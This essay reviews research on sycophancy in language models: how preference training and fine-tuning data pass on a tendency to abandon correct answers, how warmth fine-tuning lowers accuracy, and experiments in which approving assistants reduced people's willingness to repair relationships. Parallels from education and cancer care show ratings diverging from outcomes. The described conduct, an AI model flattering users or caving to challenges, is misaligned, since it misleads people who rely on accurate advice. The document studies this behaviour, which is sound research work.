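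The small average effect of preference training is therefore weak evidence about how human raters who reward comfort affect a model. Their preferences could influence these models only through the models that wrote or judged the answers.

Blank and colleagues asked OLMo 3 factual questions, challenged its correct answers in 11 ways, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO).

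They then trained new versions on the same prompts, with different pairs of models writing the answers. When Qwen3-32B's answers were labeled as preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's, the trained model gave way 35% of the time. When the labels on the same answers were reversed, it gave way 0.6% of the time, far less than before preference training.

The labels had this effect even though they did not favour agreement. About 6% of both preferred and rejected answers agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. An audit of the kind done on human preference data would have found nothing wrong.

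DPO's mathematics suggests an explanation. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the score that best fits the labels is

score = ln(probability that the preferred model writes this answer / probability that the rejected model does)

This score rewards anything the preferred model does more often, whether or not it improves the answer. Qwen3-32B gave in when challenged 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so training passed on that tendency along with the larger model's useful skills. Across 15 trained models, the log of the ratio between the rates of the two models that wrote the answers explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

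Shapira and colleagues' theorems concern a different route, in which raters prefer answers that agree with the user and training amplifies that preference. Both routes may operate in the same model. Developers could reduce the problem in the first route by choosing preferred and rejected answers from models that give way equally often. Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a varied pool, gave way slightly less often after DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced that data with the Qwen pairs, the model gave way more than twice as often as it had after SFT.

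Blank and colleagues found a large effect on OLMo 3, while *Don't Blame The Preferences* found an increase of only 3.3 points on SycEval for the same model. The difference is probably due in large part to the challenges used. SycEval's challenges name a wrong answer and often defend it, and the SFT checkpoint already gave way to them 60.5% of the time. Blank and colleagues' challenges name no alternative, so they leave more room for an increase. The 3.3-point figure also combines a rise of 6.6 points on mathematics with a fall of 4.5 on medical questions.

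### Who wrote the fine-tuning examples

The main objection to blaming SFT for sycophancy is that preference-trained models wrote many of the SFT examples. If raters taught an older assistant to comfort users, a new model could learn the habit by imitating it, and sycophancy would rise at the SFT checkpoints.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges in its limitations that frontier models generated a sizable portion of the SFT data, and that the study can't identify the influence of those models' own preference training.

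Five of SmolLM3's 22 SFT sources have Qwen3-32B in their names, which suggests that it wrote their answers. Blank and colleagues found that this model gave way very readily. Several of the sources for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are also synthetic, although others, such as OpenAssistant and Aya, consist mostly of text by human contributors.

The study allows a rough comparison of these sources. The researchers located a pattern in each released model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing. They measured how strongly each training dataset activated this pattern, relative to the average across all the training data. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets.

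In OLMo 3's SFT data, the average score was +0.052, while two human-written datasets, OpenAssistant and Aya, scored −0.016 and −0.035. In Tülu 3's SFT data, the average was +0.014, and OpenAssistant, Aya and No Robots, which is also human-written, all scored below zero. These scores are what we would expect if the objection were right, but the measure is too crude to settle the matter. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of school mathematics problems. One of them, about a farmer weighing his cows, contains nothing sycophantic, so the score must also reflect other features of the text. Human writing also differs from model writing in style, which could lower its score for reasons unrelated to sycophancy.

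An experiment by Blank and colleagues gives better evidence that imitation can teach a model sycophancy. They fine-tuned OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint on the preferred answers without the rejected ones. The model became more likely to give way, though the increase was less than half of that from DPO.

Even a base model may not be free of this influence. OLMo 3's developers included a text version of Tülu 3's SFT examples in the training before SFT. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Qwen2.5 was the only family in their study whose base model followed misleading cues at least as often as the released model. They could not test whether the data caused this.

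Comparing checkpoints can therefore show when a model acquired a habit, but not where the habit came from. A cleaner test would train two models, one on SFT examples written by people and the other on examples that differ only in being written by a preference-trained assistant.

The only human choices the study scored came from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit votes. The reply users preferred activated the agreement pattern more strongly in about 52% of pairs. This is weak evidence of a human preference for agreement, from people voting on advice given to strangers.

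### Fine-tuning for warmth

Developers can also make a model sycophantic without preference labels. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations with assistants and rewrote the assistants' replies to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on these replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

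The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

To check whether any fine-tuning would do this, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 13 points lower and 3 points higher. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that warmth was responsible.

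The warm models mostly kept their general knowledge and mathematical ability on standard tests, so they had not simply become less capable. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Warmth therefore made the models less accurate but not more cautious, which is a reason to treat comfort and caution as separate causes.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link comes from human writing, in which people who write warmly are often reluctant to contradict others. A model trained to write warmly may learn that reluctance too. This is a particular concern for the cancer patient, who is likely to be sad and may hold a hopeful but false belief about the illness. The researchers never trained a model to be both warm and willing to correct people, so the experiment doesn't show that a kind prognosis must be inaccurate.

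### Harmlessness data

None of these studies varied harmlessness data alone and then measured candour. Anthropic's 2022 comparison of assistants trained with and without harmlessness labels came closer, but it measured apparent helpfulness rather than candour. Ibrahim and colleagues measured refusals, but only to check that warmth had not changed them.

The open models would allow a direct test. OLMo 3's SFT data includes three separate sources that teach it to handle unsafe or unsuitable requests: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. All three activated the agreement pattern slightly less than the average SFT example. In Tülu 3's data, CoCoNot was among the four highest-scoring sources while WildJailbreak scored below zero, so these results don't consistently suggest that refusal data encourages agreement. The pattern was also built from opinion questions, so it would probably miss an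 assistant that simply refers the patient to the oncologist.

Researchers could retrain OLMo 3 without those sources, keep the rest of the recipe the same, and then count how often each version tells the founder about the $30 loss or gives the patient the range in months. If the version without refusal data does so more often, that would be direct evidence that training a model to be cautious also makes it withhold unwelcome help.

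## Experiments with people who asked for advice

Researchers have randomly assigned people to assistants that approve of their actions, criticise them or stay neutral. These experiments can show how people respond to flattery and how it affects them, which studies of how models learn to flatter cannot. The experiments did not test refusals or referrals to a professional, so they provide evidence about how much people like comfort, but not about the effects of cautious harm labels.

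### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by comparing 11 models with people. They used the same 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 Reddit posts as ELEPHANT, and added 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. For the Reddit posts, each model gave a one-word verdict. For the other prompts, a judge model decided whether each reply explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's actions, and the researchers calculated

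action endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes and approved of 47% of the harmful actions. For the requests for advice, Cheng and colleagues report that the models' approval rate was 48% above the human rate of 39%. They appear to mean 48 percentage points, which would make the models' rate about 87%. Their headline figure is that models approved 49% more often than people on average. According to Stanford University (2026), that average includes the Reddit posts, where a relative increase can't be calculated because the human rate was 0%.

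The formula counts only replies that explicitly approve or disapprove, because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. For a typical model, 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted. A hedged reply to the founder might therefore have been left out, but Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the ambiguous replies in other ways.

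The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts whose original readers had blamed the poster. A second group of readers would probably have sided with some of the posters. The selection also means that the test can't detect a model that is too harsh on blameless people. The models are also no longer current. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report testing models such as GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August 2025.

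Reddit is also a doubtful standard for good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above top-voted Reddit advice overall, and on effectiveness and warmth. The comparison by Cheng and colleagues is therefore good evidence that models approve of users more than people do, but weaker evidence that models give worse advice.

### Approval and criticism in a dispute

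Cheng and colleagues then tested how approval affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants each read one of four Reddit disputes and imagined being the poster. Reddit readers had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Some participants saw GPT-4o's approving reply, while others saw a critical reply in the same style that used the arguments of the Reddit user who had blamed the poster.

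In another experiment, 800 people each discussed a dispute from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

Participants in both experiments rated how right they had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to improve the situation and change something about themselves. Together, these three ratings measured their willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with approval than with criticism.

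| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the assistant's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the assistant's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Wish to use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after criticism and 50% after approval, so the effect appeared in what they wrote as well as in their ratings.

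People were harder to persuade about their own disputes. The percentages imply that after eight rounds of criticism from the assistant, participants still rated themselves about 4.2 out of 7 on average for being in the right, which is close to the middle of the scale. The other group's implied average was 5.2.

These results roughly test the prediction that users' own ratings will be more biased against candour than strangers' ratings. Approval raised rated quality by 9% and the wish to return by 13%, whether the dispute was real or imagined, so a personal stake did not visibly increase the preference for approval. The test is weak because people who imagined the dispute still took the poster's side, and they read one reply instead of having a conversation.

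The critical assistant in the second experiment was also a poor model of candour. It condemned whatever the participant had done, even though nobody had established who was at fault. A person whose friend had treated them badly may have had good reason not to apologise and to give an unfair assistant a low rating. In the imagined disputes, Reddit's verdict gives the criticism some independent support.

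Neither experiment had a neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show whether approval made people surer of themselves or criticism made them less sure. They also cover what people intended when asked minutes after the advice, not what they did later. Cheng and colleagues then told participants that the assistant's opinion had been assigned in advance, which would have spoiled any later check on whether they apologised.

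### Whether distrust protects people

Knowing that praise comes from an AI may not make users less influenced by it. Cheng and colleagues had 801 more participants read the same kind of reply to an imagined dispute, with some believing that a person had written it and others that an AI had. The supposed author made no significant difference to the reply's influence, although participants rated supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for integrity. Overall, approving replies increased participants' belief that they were right by 43% and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 21%.

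*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used the same measure of willingness to repair and found that warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them.

People may also fail to notice flattery. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants described the approving and critical assistants as objective, fair or unbiased about equally often. If users can't tell approval from impartial judgement, asking them to rate honesty may not produce labels that favour candid answers.

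### Comparison with a neutral assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral assistant, which those experiments lacked. It offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-4o tends to agree with people by default, so the researchers used a second model call to remove any remaining approval from its replies.

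In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. The sycophantic assistant got higher ratings for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for recognising people's strengths (d = 0.73), where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. But ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly (d = 0.07).

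The team then followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. Participants either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or used no assistant. The conversations were about possibly unwise choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where approval could do harm. Afterwards, people who talked to the sycophantic assistant felt better and more understood than those who talked to either of the others. They also rated the conversations as more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice.

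These advantages did not carry over into later measures. The three groups did not differ in emotional well-being, and the sycophantic group did not become more intellectually humble than the neutral group. Participants in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent as much time with other people.

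Ratings given at the end of each conversation would therefore have favoured an assistant that had no measured lasting benefit and a small negative effect. This is close to what rater myopia predicts. The challenging assistant did not improve well-being either, so the result is not evidence that being challenged helped people.

How people rate an assistant also seems to depend on the wording of the question. People rated the sycophantic assistant as more "helpful" in the three-week experiment, but no more informative in the shorter one. A developer who asks raters which answer is more helpful may be measuring how the answers made the raters feel.

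In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, those who had discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more than those who had used a neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't contradict the findings of Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone else is not the same as refusing to apologise. But it suggests that much of the difference they found came from criticism changing people's minds, and less from approval reinforcing their views. If so, an assistant would help the founder more by pointing out the $30 loss than by merely not flattering them.

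The evidence on self-image is also mixed. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people discussed political issues such as gun control with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. Ibrahim and colleagues studied three weeks of personal advice and found no significant change in how people compared themselves with the average person.

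The three-week experiment may also have been too short to show the full effect, or may have missed it because the assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone interacts with a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

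### Which assistant people choose

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three assistants, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant. The reported test statistic implies that 125 people chose one of the other two assistants and 102 chose the other, but it doesn't show which assistant got which count. So either about 20% or 25% of participants chose the assistant that challenged them.

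People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say they did so because it understood them best, and less likely to cite objective advice. The two groups were about equally likely to cite useful advice.

These choices resemble preference labels, so the earlier formulas can show what training on them might do. If the same proportions held when people chose between only the sycophantic and challenging assistants, they would choose the sycophantic one about 70% of the time. Starting from equal shares, training on that preference with a KL weight of 0.5 would raise the sycophantic assistant's share to between 83% and 88%. A sizeable minority who want to be challenged could therefore end up with an assistant that rarely challenges anyone.

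Interviews suggest that some people in that minority feel strongly about it. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots used for mental health support, one participant wished the chatbot "would fight with me a little bit more". Another noticed after months of use that it would validate anything they said. These accounts can't show how common the wish is, but they are a reason to doubt that one style suits everyone.

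The default assistant seems to be closer to a sycophantic persona than to an objective one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a default assistant with an objective persona and two personas that were sycophantic to different degrees. Participants rated the objective persona significantly lower on respect than the other three, at an average of 3.66 out of 5 compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. Their ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the default and either sycophantic persona.

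However, participants did not leave the objective assistant sooner. They averaged 3.57 exchanges per discussion with it, 3.38 with the default and 3.28 with the most sycophantic persona. Conversation length may therefore be a poor guide to how much people like an assistant, at least in a study where they can't switch to another one.

### Whether kindness offsets the dislike of criticism

If people dislike criticism mainly because it sounds cold, a developer could make a candid assistant well liked by changing its tone. Cheng and colleagues tested this in the first imagined-dispute experiment by having GPT-4o rewrite the approving and critical replies in the voice of a close friend while keeping the content the same.

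Tone did not significantly change how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so a warm critical reply was about as persuasive as a neutral one. But tone did change how much approval raised trust in the assistant's integrity. Approval raised this trust by 0.61 points when replies had a neutral tone. The interaction between tone and approval was −0.57, so approval raised trust by only about 0.04 points when replies were warm.

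On this measure, warmth removed almost all of the penalty for criticism, though the estimate is uncertain because its confidence interval only just excludes zero. Tone had no significant effect on rated quality or the wish to return after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Warmth may therefore help people keep believing that a critical assistant means well, without making them like criticism as much as approval.

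Giving both sides can also preserve trust. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or gave a balanced view before they discussed the issue with another person. They trusted the balanced chatbot (average score 5.49) and the reinforcing one (5.17) significantly more than the opposing one (4.56).

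Participants praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning but found it rigid. Their complaint is a reason not to equate candour with constant opposition, since an honest adviser agrees when the user is right. A balanced answer may be the fairest response to a political opinion, but a balanced answer to the founder could give the $30 loss no more weight than the attractive packaging.

These experiments also concern opinions, habits and relationships, not work that someone has made, so they can't show how personally the founder would take criticism of a business plan. The founder may take it more personally than criticism of a view on a public issue, or less personally than being told they treated a friend badly.

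### Following advice and feeling better later

An assistant's candor matters more if people act on its advice. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether they do in a trial with 2,302 people, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

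Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal issue reported following the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had made suggestions about hobbies. The rate was lowest among people with the most severe problems, but still 62%. It did not differ reliably between high-stakes and other advice. The figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers.

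The advice had no measurable lasting benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue had slightly lower well-being than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Ratings based only on the first measurement would therefore have favoured the hobby chats.

The early dip is consistent with help that hurts at first, but no later gain followed. The dip may also have come from thinking about a problem rather than from anything the assistant wrote. People who followed the advice reported better well-being later than those who didn't, but this was equally true for advice about hobbies. People who follow advice may be more likely to improve anyway, or to report improving.

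Luettgau and colleagues did not assign people to candid or flattering advice, so the trial can't show which would have helped more. A judge model's overall sycophancy score had no clear relationship with whether people followed the advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. These are correlations, and people who invite praise may also be readier to take advice.

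People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them. The reasons given for advice may matter too. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system justified badly. This is another reason to show the founder the arithmetic.

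## Immediate ratings and later results in teaching and medicine

The experiments on personal advice lasted a few weeks at most and relied heavily on self-reports. Schools and hospitals keep longer records, which can link students' ratings of their teachers to later exam results and patients' ratings of their doctors to later health. Unlike ordinary preference data, these records can show whether people give low ratings to help that turns out to be good for them. Most of the records concern human teachers and doctors, so they are evidence about how people rate help, not about how training changes a model.

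### Lectures that feel more instructive

Students can learn more from a class that feels less instructive. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared lectures with active sessions, in which students work with the material instead of only listening. In the twelfth week of introductory physics at Harvard, the researchers randomly assigned half of the class to an active session and the other half to a polished lecture, then swapped the halves for a later class. Both halves received identical content and handouts, and the instructor didn't try to persuade anyone that either method was better.

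After each class, students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture" and took a 12-question multiple-choice test. They scored higher after the active sessions but felt they had learned more from the lectures. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that actual learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated". According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, students did better on the test after active sessions with either of two instructors, and the researchers repeated the experiment to confirm the finding.

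Rater myopia is only part of the explanation. Students rated how much they enjoyed the class, and a student who ignored the future might prefer the lecture just because it was more enjoyable. But students also misjudged how much they learned. Even a student who cared only about the test would have chosen the lecture, wrongly expecting to learn more from it. Seeing the test results might help such a student.

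Experience with a method may also correct the forecast. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that course evaluations rose in all the Harvard courses his team had converted to active learning. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method* adds that students can discover the value of active work over a semester, although their learning may suffer early in the course. A rater who judges a single conversation doesn't have that time to discover the value of what first seemed unhelpful.

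*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal in the course, compared with 77% in classes with little. This is a correlation, and the study links students' negative perceptions to how instructors handled the activities.

Unlike the Harvard physics students, the medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised crossover trial, felt they had learned more from the active sessions and enjoyed them more. The researchers suggest that these students may have been better at judging their own learning because they already had a degree and a year of medical school behind them. If so, experienced raters might undervalue effort less than beginners do.

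### Grades in the next course

A test on the day of the class measures learning only over a very short period. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records from the US Air Force Academy to follow students into later courses. The academy assigns students to professors at random, so strong students can't seek out particular teachers. Everyone who teaches introductory calculus uses the same syllabus and exams, and the professors mark the exams jointly, which prevents a lenient one from inflating grades. Students must then take courses that build on calculus, such as engineering, even if they learned little in the first course.

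Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's effect on students' results in calculus and in those later courses. They ranked the professors by both effects and by student ratings. Ratings correlated at 0.36 with calculus results and at −0.31 with later results. The professor whose students did worst in later courses, after adjusting for other factors, had the sixth best ratings and the seventh best calculus results.

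These students' ratings followed their calculus grades, so they weren't simply rewarding comfort, but the grades were a poor guide to later achievement. The professors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suspect that less experienced ones taught closely to it while others spent time on broader understanding. Students of senior professors did worse in calculus than students of junior lecturers but better afterwards. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

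Hindsight ratings can therefore fail if they come too early. A rater who waited for the calculus exam would know more than one who judged the first class, but might still reward the worse teacher. The algebra student's exam in two weeks might also be too early to judge the help, if the next course depends on understanding the algebra.

But the effects were small. A professor who was one standard deviation better than average raised calculus results by about 5% of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.6% of the points in the course. The conflict between calculus results and later results is also uncertain. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.68, but the direct estimate of the relationship was not statistically significant and implies a correlation of only about −0.15. The link between high ratings and poor later results appeared on all six rating questions that Carrell and West report, but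 on three of them it was significant only at the loose 10% level.

### A chatbot that gives hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues in 2025, tested help much like the algebra student's in a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers gave one group of mathematics students in Turkey an ordinary chatbot, GPT Base, for practice sessions. Another group had GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group used only traditional resources such as textbooks. Students then took an exam without a chatbot.

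The table gives each group's results relative to the control group. The practice figures come from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

| | Practice, with the chatbot | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (gives answers) | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor (gives hints) | +127% | Close to zero |

The ordinary chatbot improved students' practice scores but left them worse prepared for the exam. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students copied the chatbot's answers, including flawed ones, without fully understanding the material. It also reports a significant mismatch between how much students thought they had learned and how they performed. Asking them at the end of each session how much they had learned would therefore have been a poor way to predict their exam results.

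Practice scores were a better guide in one respect, because they favoured the tutor over the ordinary chatbot. But they were misleading about whether the ordinary chatbot was better than no chatbot. A developer who compared only the two chatbots would have chosen the right one but missed the harm done by the other.

Students who used GPT Tutor did better in practice than the control group, which used the textbook without a chatbot, but the two groups did about equally well on the exam. The tutor therefore avoided a loss in exam performance, but the trial gives no reason to think that its hints prepare students better than a refusal that sends them back to the textbook. The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because GPT Tutor had the teachers' input as well, and some of its advantage over GPT Base may have come from better guidance.

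Whether difficulty helps also depends on what the learner will have to do later. GPT Base harmed students once they lost access to it, which may not matter to someone who will always have an assistant and doesn't want the skill. The difficulty also has to come from the material. A student practices algebra by working out where an attempt at an exercise went wrong, but not by deciphering an obscure hint. A student who gives up after three hints may learn less than one who studies a worked solution.

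### False hopes and good ratings

A study of cancer patients is a closer parallel to the patient who asks how long people usually live. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,193 people whose lung or colorectal cancer had already spread at diagnosis. Chemotherapy can prolong these patients' lives by weeks or months but can't cure them. Interviewers asked them how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. An answer other than "not at all likely" came from 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer.

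Patients also rated how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, gave them as much information as they wanted, encouraged questions and treated them with respect. The table shows how many patients in each group didn't recognise that chemotherapy wouldn't cure them.

| Communication score (out of 100) | Lung cancer | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 61% | 72% |
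| 80–99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After the researchers adjusted for other differences, patients who gave a perfect score had 1.9 times the odds of such a misunderstanding compared with those who gave less than 80. Weeks and colleagues warn that doctors who improve patients' understanding may leave them less satisfied.

The survey can't show that doctors got high scores because they spoke hopefully, since the researchers had no record of what doctors told patients. Hopeful people may rate everyone generously, and some patients may have understood the truth but preferred not to tell an interviewer. The survey also recorded beliefs and ratings at the same time, so it can't show whether patients later changed their opinion of a doctor. The misunderstanding could still affect important treatment decisions. Weeks and colleagues cite research in which patients would accept toxic treatment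 for a 1% chance of a cure, but not for a substantial increase in life expectancy without a cure.

*Expectations and perception of cancer treatment goals in previously untreated patients* similarly found that patients mostly rated communication highly, yet more than 80% of those receiving chemotherapy to ease their disease thought it might cure them. But patients with incurable disease were more likely to report that doctors hadn't explained everything in a way they could understand, so the ratings may have partly reflected the problem.

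*Communication of Bad News to Patients*, a randomised trial from 2015, gives better evidence of cause. In the trial, 100 patients at a supportive care centre watched videos of actors playing doctors. Both doctors gave bad news to a patient with advanced cancer, one more optimistically than the other. They made the same number of empathetic statements and had the same posture. On a scale from 0 (most compassionate) to 50 (least compassionate), participants gave the more optimistic doctor a 15 and the other a 23. They also found the more optimistic doctor more trustworthy.

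This trial held courtesy largely constant and varied the message, which comes close to the test that audits of preference data lack. It suggests that kindness can't fully make up for unwelcome content. However, an optimistic message isn't necessarily false. The trial measured what viewers liked, and because it used actors, there were no later outcomes to show which doctor would have helped a real patient more.

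### Satisfaction and survival

In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) followed 51,946 American adults who had rated their health care, mostly on how well doctors communicated. The most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care the next year than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. Among the 36,428 people with mortality records, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied over an average of 3.9 years.

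These figures adjust for differences in income, insurance, chronic disease, self-rated health and earlier use of health care. When the researchers left out people who rated their health as poor and had three or more chronic diseases, the difference in the risk of death grew to 44%. If the very sick had produced the result, one would expect the difference to shrink.

One explanation is that doctors please patients by granting requests for unnecessary tests and treatments, which carry risks. Fenton and colleagues also point out that doctors often have to raise subjects that may disturb patients, such as substance abuse. If patients give them lower ratings for this, payments linked to patient satisfaction would discourage such conversations.

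Other researchers quickly objected in a letter titled *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012), which suggested several methodological reasons why satisfied patients might have higher costs and mortality. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) describe an important one in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*. Severely ill people are more likely to die, and they also get more attention from doctors and may rate them more highly for it. When a study takes the rating and the outcome from the same person, the effect of illness can look like an effect of satisfaction.

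Sanghavi and colleagues avoided the problem by using two almost entirely separate samples of patients. For 100,743 primary care practitioners, they used insurance claims from one sample to measure unnecessary services, such as early scans for ordinary back pain, and took patient ratings from the other. If indulging patients earned good ratings, practitioners whose patients received the most unnecessary care should have been rated higher.

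Patients' ratings of practitioners had almost no relationship to how much unnecessary care the practitioners' patients received. Researchers divided practitioners into ten groups by the amount of unnecessary care. On a ten-point scale, average ratings differed by no more than 0.058 points between any two groups, except on waiting times. Ratings of waiting times were 0.448 points lower in the group with the most unnecessary care than in the group with the least.

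This is good evidence against the idea that doctors can raise their ratings by ordering needless tests. It is weaker evidence about candour, because a patient who doesn't care about an extra scan may care a great deal about being told of a poor prognosis. The study also compared practitioners, so it can't show how an individual patient reacted to a refusal.

Some research finds that good ratings are associated with good outcomes. *Validation of the person-centred coordinated care experience questionnaire (P3CEQ)* cites a body of work in which better patient experiences consistently accompanied safer and more effective care. *Racial and ethnic disparities in self-reported general and mental health status* cites a study of lung cancer in which White, Hispanic and Asian patients who reported better experiences with specialists had lower mortality. These correlations could also be confounded,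 but they make it hard to argue that patients generally prefer worse care. Listening and explaining clearly are both pleasant and useful. What is pleasant and what is useful are more likely to conflict when the useful information is itself distressing.

### After patients hear a prognosis

Discussing prognosis doesn't seem to damage patients' relationship with their doctor, as we would expect if they resented being told the truth. Van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues (2020) reviewed 18 studies in *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*. Patients whose doctors discussed prognosis understood it better, and their relationship with the doctor was no worse and sometimes better.

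One study in the review followed 590 patients whose cancer had progressed despite chemotherapy. Patients who said a doctor had given them a life expectancy estimate had more realistic expectations than the others. They were not significantly sadder or more anxious, and they did not report a worse relationship with the doctor.

Another study measured patients' alliance with their oncologists after 265 patients had recorded consultations. Discussion of prognosis made no significant difference within a week, but after three months, patients whose consultations had included more of it reported a larger improvement in the alliance. This would be expected if the benefits of candour take time to appear in ratings. But patients' confidence in getting information showed no such change, and neither measure was related to whether patients themselves reported having discussed life expectancy.

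Doctors in these studies chose which patients to tell, and they may have been franker with those who seemed ready. That would make frankness look safer than it is. The video trial avoided this problem by assigning the message, but its viewers saw only a short scene and had no relationship with the doctor. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if a frank doctor makes a worse first impression but patients later come to value the information.

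In a study of 86 men with advanced cancer, those who reported a full discussion of their prognosis were less depressed than those who reported a brief one or none. But among men whose oncologists reported a full discussion, those who thought their outlook was worse were more anxious. Both results are correlations in a small group, but they are enough reason not to assume that frankness is always harmless.

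The timing of these discussions also matters. Among 178 patients with advanced cancer in the same review, understanding of the illness improved only in those who reported a recent discussion of prognosis, and not in those who had discussed it only at earlier visits, so one frank conversation may not be enough. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, a later review, found some of its most promising results in trials that assessed whether patients were ready for the information before giving it.

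Clinicians also hold back for less noble reasons. *Discussions of Life Expectancy and Changes in Illness Understanding* notes that many oncologists worry about making patients needlessly hopeless or upset, and about how patients will see them. Van der Velden and colleagues cite research in which oncologists gave vague answers like "months to years" and emphasised the best case. An assistant trained on medical conversations could pick up the same habits even without preference labels.

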